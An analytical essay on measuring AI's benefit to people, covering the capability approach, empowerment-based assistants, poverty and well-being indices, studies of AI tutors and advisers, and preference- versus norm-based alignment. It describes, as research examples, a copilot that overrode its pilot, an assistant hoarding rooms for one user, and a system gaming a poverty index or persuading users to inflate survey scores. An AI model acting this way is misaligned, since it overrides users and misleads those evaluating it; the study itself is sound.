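Sen often describes capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value". In a 2006 article on Sen and John Stuart Mill, Sugden objected that this phrase lets other people judge whether a person has good reason to want something. His own standard, the opportunity criterion, is whether people can get whatever they may come to want, provided they are willing to pay what it costs others to supply it.

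Today, a woman trying to give up smoking might want the shop to be shut on Friday. Sugden would count being able to buy cigarettes on Friday as an opportunity for her, because she may want them by then and he treats her as responsible for her choices on both days. In 2004 he proved that a competitive market meets his criterion under standard assumptions, even if people's preferences are inconsistent. Roughly, if someone will pay more for a thing than it costs to supply, a trader can profit by offering it.

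This avoids paternalism more fully than Sen's approach, but it takes what people start with as given. A market can satisfy the criterion even if Owen stays at home because he can't afford a wheelchair.

### What counts as help from an AI system?

In a 2020 article, the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered several targets for AI alignment, including people's instructions, preferences and interests. An assistant that served a user's interests would do what was best for him, even if he asked for something else. Gabriel thought people agree widely about much of what makes a life go well, such as health, security and relationships with others. But knowing each person's interests does not settle what to do when they conflict, and he then looked for principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

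London and Heidari distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker expands its owner's options by letting her play music without touching her phone, but for most people this benefit is trivial. A system benefits someone meaningfully if it improves their access to central capabilities or helps them with the goals that make up their own idea of a good life. For example, an older man who is becoming forgetful might use an AI system to plan meals and keep track of his shopping, and so keep living independently.

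They also set two limits on how a system may treat people. It must not leave someone without any way of living above the basic thresholds, and it must not close off the kinds of life she values most unless it leaves her something at least as good by her own values. The second limit seems to rule out a system that gives a woman a hundred small conveniences but prevents her from keeping her job as a teacher.

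London and Heidari measure a person's goals by her informed, considered values, which they distinguish from the "mundane preferences" she may act on at a given moment. A thumbs-up mostly records mundane preferences. Their account therefore doesn't use preferences for the thresholds, but above them it relies on something close to Harsanyi's informed preferences, which nobody can observe directly. They don't assume that a person can rank every possible life, so she may have several best ones. They offer the model to help developers think, not as a basis for software that checks compliance.

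Ratti and Graves propose a more practical audit of which conversion factors a system's developers have assumed. They cite a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used health care spending as a stand-in for need, so it wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable guide to need only among people who can get care. In a hypothetical example, a company uses AI to choose which diabetic patients should receive prepared meals. Auditors would ask whether the developers had assumed that every patient has a freezer and a microwave.

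The same question applies to parents who ask a chatbot about a child's diarrhoea. "See a doctor today" is good advice for a family with a clinic nearby, but doesn't much help a family a day's journey from one. Annotators who live near clinics might all prefer that answer, and their labels would not show who could act on it. Ratti and Graves describe how such an audit would work, but do not report carrying one out.

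### Training an assistant to keep options open

Some computer scientists have tried to build assistants that help people without learning what they want. They use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect the state she ends up in:

E(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′ | s)

In this formula, s is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, or how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A prisoner who can only stay in his cell has an empowerment of 0 bits, and someone who can reach any of four rooms has 2 bits.

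*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors but does not know where a person wants to go. Door A is too small for her, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The robot can maximise her empowerment by opening B and C.

In one of their simulations, four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that tried to infer her goal, treating every square as a possible goal, got her there in 50% of trials and sometimes put a block on the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time. But when the goal-inferring assistant had only two possible goals to consider, one of them correct, it also succeeded every time, and she arrived in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant.

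Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. They rewarded one version of the copilot for landing and for keeping a wide range of positions within reach, a rough measure of empowerment. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% with a copilot trained without the empowerment reward. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

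Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the actions a person actually chooses. They prove that, over a long enough period, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, but real people want to be in some states far more often than others. They did not test their assistant with real people, but in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it helped a simulated cook score 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the cook's reward.

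Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained it on programs people had written, using a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they accepted.

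Ellis and colleagues used no preference labels in training but relied partly on preferences to show that the assistant was better. That seems reasonable, because the programmers were judging help with their own work and could see whether they had to undo what the assistant had done.

### Do more reachable states mean more capability?

Empowerment captures part of what Sen meant. A woman who could either eat or fast tomorrow has 1 bit of empowerment over whether she is fed, while a starving woman has 0. But if the first woman always fasts, her effective empowerment is also 0, because a choice that never varies carries no information about the outcome.

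Both measures count states regardless of whether they matter. A customer gains 1 bit when a shop expands its range from 8 soaps to 16, and so does a prisoner when an unlocked door lets him reach a second room. A designer could leave soap out of the description of the states, or give some states more weight, but would then need the prisoner's preferences or a list like Nussbaum's to decide which states to leave out or favor.

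People also use up options to live as they want. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. On Sen's view, being able to raise a family is valuable partly because people can choose to raise one. An assistant that only kept options open, like the copilot that hovered and never let anyone land, would stop people from using those options.

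Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving her colleagues nowhere to meet. The team tested for this effect in simulated grids where an assistant learned to help one person while a bystander pursued his own goals. The bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so a different objective could reduce the harm. To choose one, a designer would have to decide how much of the manager's freedom to give up for her colleagues' freedom.

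## How could AI's benefit to people be measured in capabilities?

A designer who has to weigh the manager's freedom against that of her colleagues needs a way to measure both. Economists and health researchers have turned Sen's ideas into several working measures. Each required compromises, and a measure of AI's benefit to people probably would too.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. Sen and the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq developed it so that governments would look beyond national income. As *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) explains, the index measures health by life expectancy, education by years of schooling, and living standards by income per person.

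The index first puts each dimension on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formula for health as

health score = (life expectancy − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

where the minimum and maximum are fixed limits. Income uses the same formula with logarithms, so an extra $1,000 raises a poor country's score more than a rich one's.

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 got 0.7, the same as a country scoring 0.7 on all three. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the UNDP changed the formula because the arithmetic mean treated the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so that long lives could fully make up for a lack of schooling. The HDI is now the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores. The second country still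 gets 0.7, but the first gets 0.62.

The change also altered how much income a year of life is worth in the index. In a poor country with an income of $800 per person and a life expectancy of 55, one more year of life expectancy would offset a $77 fall in income under the old formula, but only a $45 fall under the new one. The new figure is lower because income is the country's weaker score and now counts for more. In a country with an income of $60,000 per person and a life expectancy of 82, the extra year would offset a fall of about $5,800 under both formulas. These figures use the limits from recent editions of the HDI (20 to 85 years, and $100 to $75,000). Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected in 2010 that the new index put a low value on longevity in poor countries.

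William Easterly and Laura Freschi of New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI) complained that the new index also lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A defender of the index replied in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that people should judge the method by its principles, not by which region it makes look worse. He also questioned the claimed drop in scores, but NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) isolated the effect of the new mean and found a sizeable drop. The appeal to principles does not answer Ravallion's objection, since the value of a year of life is a matter of principle.

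### Counting deprivations together

The HDI uses national averages, so it cannot show whether the people who lack schooling are also ill. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that counts each person's deprivations together. Since 2010 the UNDP and researchers at Oxford have used it for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

Suppose researchers check four people for four equally weighted deprivations: poor nutrition, no schooling, unsafe water and no electricity. Asha has all four, Bram has two, Chloe has one and Dev has none. If the researchers count anyone with at least half of the deprivations as poor, Asha and Bram are poor. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations among them:

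0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

If Bram acquires a third deprivation, the index rises to 0.44, but a headcount stays the same because half the people are still poor. Chloe's deprivation doesn't count, though it would if the cut-off were a quarter.

The method needs only a yes or no for each deprivation, so nobody has to measure how badly a person lacks something. But somebody has to choose the cut-off and the weights. The global index gives health, education and living standards a third each, then divides each third equally among its indicators, so the death of a child adds as much to a household's score as lacking electricity, clean cooking fuel and decent housing combined. Ravallion objected to this too.

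The data also limit the choice of dimensions. Researchers must know which deprivations occur together, so all the information about a household has to come from one survey. Most of the available surveys cover water and schooling, but few cover violence or the quality of people's work, so the global index leaves these out.

### Asking people what they are able to do

Both indices mostly record functionings. The MPI counts a household that cooks on wood as deprived, whether it cannot afford gas or prefers wood. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* notes that functionings are easier to measure, while capabilities are barely detectable.

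ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults that Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012, comes closer to Sen's idea. It asks how far a person is able to feel settled and secure; have love, friendship and support; be independent; achieve and progress; and have enjoyment and pleasure. The researchers drew these five from interviews with members of the British public. Each question has four answers, which gives 1,024 combinations.

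The weights also came from the public. Researchers described possible lives to people, for example one with plenty of friendship but little independence, and asked which feature was best and which was worst. They fitted values to these choices with a statistical model related to Luce's rule, on a scale from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Moving from a little love, friendship and support to quite a lot adds about 0.09, and moving from there to the highest level adds about 0.04.

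The public sets the weights in ICECAP-A, so a lonely woman's low expectations cannot reduce how much friendship counts. But she still describes her own situation, and after years of loneliness she may say she has quite a lot of support. ICECAP-A captures something closer to freedom than the other two measures do, but it depends more on people's own accounts.

### Who gains from an AI adviser?

A rating can record whether a user likes a chatbot's advice. A capability measure would record what she was able to do with the advice, and whether other people could do the same. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) with 640 people in Kenya who ran small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls.

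The researchers surveyed the owners three times, then gave a randomly chosen group an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could use through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received standard business guides, so both groups got help and had similar reasons to report good results. The researchers surveyed the owners four more times over about two months and combined revenue and profits into one index.

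On average, the adviser raised performance by 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. For businesses that had been performing below the median, it lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 10% of revenue and profits. For the rest, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, although this estimate is less certain and the true effect could be zero.

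Usage figures would not have revealed the difference. Owners in both groups who used the adviser for their businesses asked about one business question a week, and people who judged the questions found no clear difference in quality. In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation and finds that neither the questions nor the advice accounted for the gap. The gap seems to have come from which suggestions owners chose to follow. According to Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger ones chose advice that fitted their circumstances.

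In the terms of the capability approach, business judgement was a conversion factor. A developer that averaged the results across all the owners would have concluded that the adviser made little difference to anyone. But profit is only a resource, and an owner who earned 15% more by working every evening may have lost something that the index did not cover.

### What can people do when the AI is gone?

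Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured whether help from AI leaves a person more capable afterwards. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, others used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third group had only their usual materials.

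KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the third group, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Pupils with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test. In surveys, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. A developer relying on these ratings would have seen no reason to fix the ordinary chatbot and would have overestimated the tutor's benefit.

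A short period of help can have a similar effect on adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised online experiments. Some participants worked through a set of problems with access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

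| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first gap is probably too large because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second version instead used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. In that version, people who said they had mainly asked AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this result.

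Participants who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though the difference was clear in only two of the three experiments. Liu and colleagues treat this as a loss of persistence. But participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some who skipped a fraction problem may have been able to solve it but chose not to. They would then be more like the person who is fasting than the one who is starving. Paying for correct answers would help distinguish participants who couldn't solve the problems from those who chose not to.

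Other recent evidence is mixed. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites this experiment and a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed in the clinics over the same period. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

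By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier AI use did no detectable harm. Participants with less education did slightly better afterwards, although the questions were about the task they had just finished. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, against 60.5% for a control group. The comparison included 52 students, only 16 of them in the control group.

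AI help therefore does not always weaken people's skills, but nearly all of these studies tested people within minutes or weeks. The studies more consistently find that a person's performance with AI is a poor guide to their performance without it.

Whether it matters that a person can do something only with AI depends on the skill. Nobody judges a short-sighted woman's ability to read by taking away her glasses, and a blind man who uses AI to read his post has gained a capability even if he still can't read it unaided. Unaided performance matters more when the tool may fail, as in a clinic, or when later learning depends on the skill, as algebra depends on fractions. A capability measure would need to record what people can do with and without the AI, and someone would have to decide which counts for each task.

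The user may also be the wrong person to test. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft study, not yet peer-reviewed, of 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish schools in 2025. The teachers used AI, and the pupils' engagement fell.

### Who decides what counts?

The UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, is devoted to AI. In its survey of 21 countries, 70% of people in those with low or medium HDI scores expected AI to make them more productive. Such expectations can be wrong, as they presumably were for the Kenyan owners whose profits fell. The report still ranks countries by the HDI, which cannot isolate the effect of AI because income and life expectancy change for many other reasons.

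*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring AI systems directly by six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The researchers chose these themselves, building on earlier surveys of what people in many countries value. They would combine questionnaires with records such as sickness absence, though they admit that absence can rise either because people are more ill or because they find it easier to take leave.

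Most of their indicators are functionings. Taking part in religious or contemplative practices counts towards spiritual well-being, so a woman who is free to worship but doesn't want to would score lower than one who worships. In the companion theory, Ruan defines value by the lasting capabilities a system adds, but puts off deciding how to measure them.

Their basic formula is a weighted sum of the six scores, which brings back the problem the UNDP tried to fix in 2010. Ruan and colleagues deal with it through separate rules. A system should not pass if any important dimension falls below an agreed threshold or any group suffers an unacceptable loss. In their invented example, a company's AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy and security, so the company has to redesign the system. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a real workplace or worked out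 the weights.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues also describe, covers seven dimensions, including faith, and combines their scores with a geometric mean. One advantage is that researchers have already applied it to 28 models. But it scores the models' answers, not their effects on the people who read them. A model could get a perfect score and still produce results like those in Kenya, where similar advice helped some owners and harmed others.

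In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) proposes that the people affected by a system choose the capabilities through a democratic process. This fits Sen's view that the choice should stay open to public discussion. For instance, shopkeepers might add working hours to the Kenyan index. But different groups would choose different capabilities, so a developer could no longer compare its systems on a single scale.

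### A check or a training signal?

An evaluation measure compares whole systems after people have used them, but a training signal has to score individual outputs, and a developer needs many scores quickly. A user can press a thumbs-up button within seconds of reading an answer, but the Turkish pupils took their tests at the end of each 90-minute session, and the Kenyan surveys took two months.

It is even harder to work out which replies helped. If a pupil gets 200 replies from a tutor and then one exam mark, the developer has only that mark from which to estimate the effect of each reply, and it also depends on her teacher's lessons and how well she slept. Even to compare two whole systems, a simple trial would need about 12,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the size of the average effect in Kenya. Using earlier measurements of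 the same people, as Otis and colleagues did, reduces the number, but a developer could not run such a trial for every change to a model.

Economists partly address this problem by predicting a slow outcome from quick ones. A developer could run one large trial to learn which features of a conversation go with better exam results, then reward those features. The prediction is reliable only if the quick measures capture every way the tutor affects exam results, and still do after training has changed the tutor. In the Turkish experiment, the obvious quick measure was the number of practice problems solved, and the ordinary chatbot raised that number while lowering exam scores.

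Training would also teach an AI system to exploit flaws in the index. Suppose the system advises Asha, Bram, Chloe and Dev, and is rewarded for lowering the poverty index. It can remove one deprivation from one person.

| Whom the system helps | Index afterwards | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Asha, from four deprivations to three | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| Bram, from two to one | 0.25 | 0.125 |
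| Chloe, from one to none | 0.375 | 0 |

The system is rewarded twice as much for helping Bram as for helping Asha, who is worse off, because Bram crosses the cut-off. Governments also have an incentive to favour people they can move across a cut-off, but a training algorithm would respond to it consistently. A questionnaire such as ICECAP-A has a different weakness, because a chatbot rewarded for its users' answers could raise their scores by persuading lonely people that they have plenty of support.

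Ruan and colleagues say that their measure is not a ready-made reward function. Yet they also propose that AI systems should maximise

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. If both weights are one half, a chatbot that raises engagement by 10 points and lowers flourishing by 4 increases its reward by 3. The thresholds that would stop this appear in their rules for approving a system, but not in the formula for training one.

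For now, capability measures are much better suited to checking AI systems than to training them. A trial can be slow if it is used only to decide whether to release or withdraw an AI tutor, and random assignment makes it possible to attribute differences in pupils' results to the tutor. The developer would have to keep the test out of training and avoid using the same trial to choose among too many versions. If 20 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 0.09 better than it is. A second trial with new pupils and a different exam would reveal this overestimate.

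The results of a trial can still influence training indirectly. A developer that learned from the Turkish experiment could add a line to its rubric that rewards the tutor for asking for the pupil's own attempt before helping, which an AI judge can check within seconds. The developer would still have to repeat the exam, because the version of the tutor that gave hints removed the harm to pupils' results but did not improve them.

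## Do the alternatives to preferences escape the same objections?

Developers can use an exam to check an AI tutor because teachers largely agree on what pupils should learn. Most chatbot requests have no such test. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write as harshly as possible to his sister, who missed their father's 80th birthday. The developer needs a standard for a good answer, and people's preferences may still be the best one available.

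### The case for keeping preferences

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from people's behaviour. He uses "preferences" to mean rankings of whole futures, which cover everything a person cares about, including other people. Marcus's preferences therefore include how he wants to get on with Ellen in ten years as well as what he wants to say to her tonight.

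Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in 2017, with a model they called the off-switch game, that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant could send the message for Marcus. It estimates a 70% chance that he would be glad, which is worth 10 to him, and a 30% chance that he would regret it, which is worth −30. Sending the message has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows him the message first and he knows what he wants, he will approve it only if he would be glad, so asking has an expected value of 7. But if he is so angry that he would approve it either way, asking has an expected value of −2, the same as sending it without asking.

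Russell's version answers some of the earlier objections. The mother who gives up her hip operation for her son gets what she cares about, and Russell need not claim that she is better off, because he isn't trying to measure welfare. Ron's request for the useless medicine is only evidence of what he wants, which is to recover. Russell would also let designers discount malice, as Harsanyi did. He acknowledges that changing preferences and conflicts between people are still problems. Uncertainty doesn't help with missing preferences either, since a machine that is unsure whether Marcus prefers honesty or peace still assumes that he prefers one of them.

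Developers also have practical reasons to keep using preferences. Labels cost little to collect, and when users supply them, they come from people the answers affect. Developers can also compare labels with later choices, such as whether Marcus sends the message he rated highly. Wang expects developers to go on using preferences partly because data on behaviour are abundant and the alternatives tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic. But an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty, so Russell's proposal defends preferences better than it defends RLHF as developers usually practise it.

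### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an approach to AI "preferentist" if it relies on some of these four theses:

- People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were trying to satisfy their preferences as far as possible.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
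- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Someone can accept one thesis without the others. Harsanyi, for example, knew that people often choose badly but still wanted to satisfy their informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise all four theses, though they accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort.

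In place of the last two theses, "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. The paper argues that RLHF already works roughly like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. When annotators judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, their labels are evidence of what helpfulness and harmlessness require.

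On their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. It helps her make informed choices but leaves the hard ones to her, and it lets her values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and might refuse a request to harm someone directly. It could warn Marcus that his message may end all contact with Ellen and suggest a firm one instead, but still help with the harsh version if he insists. It would probably refuse to write a threat. Ellen's interests limit what the assistant may do, so nobody has to measure her hurt and his satisfaction on the same scale, as Russell's machine would.

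The norms should come from agreement among the people they affect. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers would favour the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Where people have not agreed, developers could use norms that those people would agree to. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own norms. Disagreement is most dangerous when a system does affect outsiders, but the researchers expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right, since drivers who value their time very differently can still agree to stop at red lights.

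### Recording what people care about, and why

A woman who puts her career before her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or pressured by her family. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes from cases like this that preferences contain too little information to guide AI. Economists need a view of what matters, beyond the preferences themselves, to decide which choices to exclude, as Harsanyi excluded "spurious" preferences, and even to decide which comparisons to ask about. For instance, to learn whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know to ask about cases where telling the truth has a downside.

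Edelman and colleagues also criticise written principles. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and the word "helpful" does not settle which is right. If the developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact.

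Their alternative is "thick models of value", which give values a structure that can include the reasons for them. They compare this structure to a grammar, because it limits what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. In one version, a value is something a person pays attention to in making a meaningful choice, provided it is not merely a means to something else. Getting rich would usually not count, because people want money for other things. A user who wants to live healthily may turn out to care more about enjoying physical activity than about test results. Moral graph elicitation, the interview method in which participants judge which values are wiser, uses this definition.

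An assistant of this kind would first ask Marcus what matters to him about the message. He might say that he wants Ellen to understand how long their father waited for her, and that he and Ellen used to be honest with each other. The assistant could then write a severe message that describes the wait and leaves out the insults. Another man might ask for the same harsh message because his sister has mistreated him for years and he wants to end contact. A short, final message might serve him better. A label recording a preference for the harsher draft would be the same for both men.

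But Marcus may simply want to hurt Ellen. If the assistant keeps questioning him until he names something that qualifies as a value, he may be accepting its suggestion instead of reporting what he cares about. Edelman and colleagues say it is still an open research question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. They also acknowledge that their approach is mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

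Proponents of "full-stack alignment" chose that name because they also want to change the institutions around AI systems. On a social media platform, a user's wish for connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. They suggest that an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users at once and pay an AI company according to how much it improved their lives by their own values. The company would then have less reason to flatter users. But the intermediary would face much the same difficulties in measuring those improvements as in measuring capabilities, and the company would gain from any flaw in the measure.

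### What developers write about a user's good

In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company lists five things that Claude should consider when helping someone. The table applies them to Marcus.

| What Claude should consider | In Marcus's case |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | A harsh message |
| Final goals | Perhaps an apology from Ellen |
| Unstated standards for the answer | The message should sound like him |
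| Autonomy | He may decide how to deal with his own family |
| Wellbeing | How he will fare in the long term, including his ties with his family |

The first three are close to what Russell means by preferences. The last goes beyond what Marcus has asked for, although Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can object but should then try to fix it the user's way. By the same reasoning, Claude could warn Marcus that the message may backfire and then write it. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, which would include Ellen.

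Anthropic doesn't offer a theory of welfare. It says that users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, a test much like Harsanyi's informed preferences. Otherwise, it appeals to humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful and moralising is disrespectful. These judgments resemble Hausman's platitudes and have the same limits. They count against encouraging Marcus to break with his family and against lecturing him, but they don't settle how hard Claude should try to change his mind.

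OpenAI sets similar limits in its Model Spec. In its 2025 revisions, it told its models not to be sycophantic and to support users' connections with other people instead of encouraging emotional reliance on the chatbot. So both companies ask their models to serve users' wants only within limits that depend partly on a view of what is good for users.

### Do norms settle hard choices?

Wang argues that replacing preferences with norms for a role still leaves some options incomparable, because the norms can conflict. A good assistant should respect Marcus's wishes and also care about how his relationship with Ellen turns out. Even if every expert agreed on both norms, they might agree that no exact weighting of them was correct.

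Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the partial answer that a good assistant doesn't have to rank the options. It can show Marcus a blunt draft and a gentle one and let him choose, much as a chatbot could offer the grieving man two eulogies. But the assistant still has to decide whether to warn Marcus before he chooses, and how strongly. It can't leave that decision to him, because asking whether he wants a warning already warns him.

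Wang suggests detecting hard choices with several reward models that weigh the same considerations slightly differently. If they all score the same option highest, the system takes it; otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose the blunt draft scores 9 for candour and 3 for kindness, the gentle one 5 and 8, and an insulting one 9 and 0.

| Weight on candour | Blunt | Gentle | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
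| 40% | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |

All three models score the insulting draft lowest, but they rank the other two differently. If fixing a clumsy sentence in the blunt draft raised its score by 0.1 in every model, the rankings would still differ. The method therefore handles small improvements better than a single score does. But somebody has to choose the range of weights. If the range ran from 60% to 80%, every model would score the blunt draft highest and the choice would no longer count as hard. Wang offers the method as a concept and has not tested it.

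Wang also concedes that the argument may not apply directly to language models. It concerns systems that optimise over real options, such as a driverless car choosing a path, whereas a language model predicts text and can easily produce the sentence "this is a hard choice". Wang doubts that producing that sentence amounts to weighing the options. This may not matter much for Marcus, because a chatbot that reliably tells him when a choice is hard, and sets out both sides, would be useful whether or not it has weighed them. But Wang doubts that developers could get this reliability from human labels, because most people do not distinguish incomparable options from equal ones.

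People can also settle a hard choice by a fair procedure without finding the correct weights. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel to reach patients in the United States. Sending livers farther gives sicker patients a better chance of getting one, but the livers spend longer in transit. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, set aside any that another rule beat on at least one measure and matched or beat on the others, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Norms for an assistant could be set in a similar way, but they would then depend on who took part.

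### Who gets a say in the norms?

An agreement can benefit everyone and still be unfair, because some people enter the negotiation with little power. Suppose a company and a patients' group are negotiating norms for a medical chatbot. An agreement would produce £10 million a year for them to share, and they divide equally whatever they gain over having no agreement. If both would otherwise get nothing, each gets £5 million. If the company could make £6 million without an agreement, they divide only the remaining £4 million, so the company gets £8 million and the patients get £2 million, though both still gain from the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem, and say that the parties may need to start from a fair position, or that the norms should be ones nobody could reasonably reject.

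Low expectations cause a different problem. Parents who have never had a doctor might ask only that a medical chatbot be polite and answer quickly. If the norms depend on what people actually request, these parents' adapted preferences will affect the norms just as they affected the ratings. The standard of reasonable rejection does better, because the parents would have good reason to reject a norm that let the chatbot leave out danger signs, even if none of them complained. However, someone has to recognise that reason on their behalf, and will need either a view of what the parents would want if they knew more or a list of basic needs like Nussbaum's.

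Recording what people care about doesn't avoid the problem either. A woman who always eats last may say that she pays attention to whether her family has had enough, and she may value this for its own sake. It would count as a value under Edelman and colleagues' definition, even if she holds it partly because her family taught her that she deserves less. Edelman and colleagues would look for a later value that she sees as an improvement, but whether she sees one depends on the ideas she has met.

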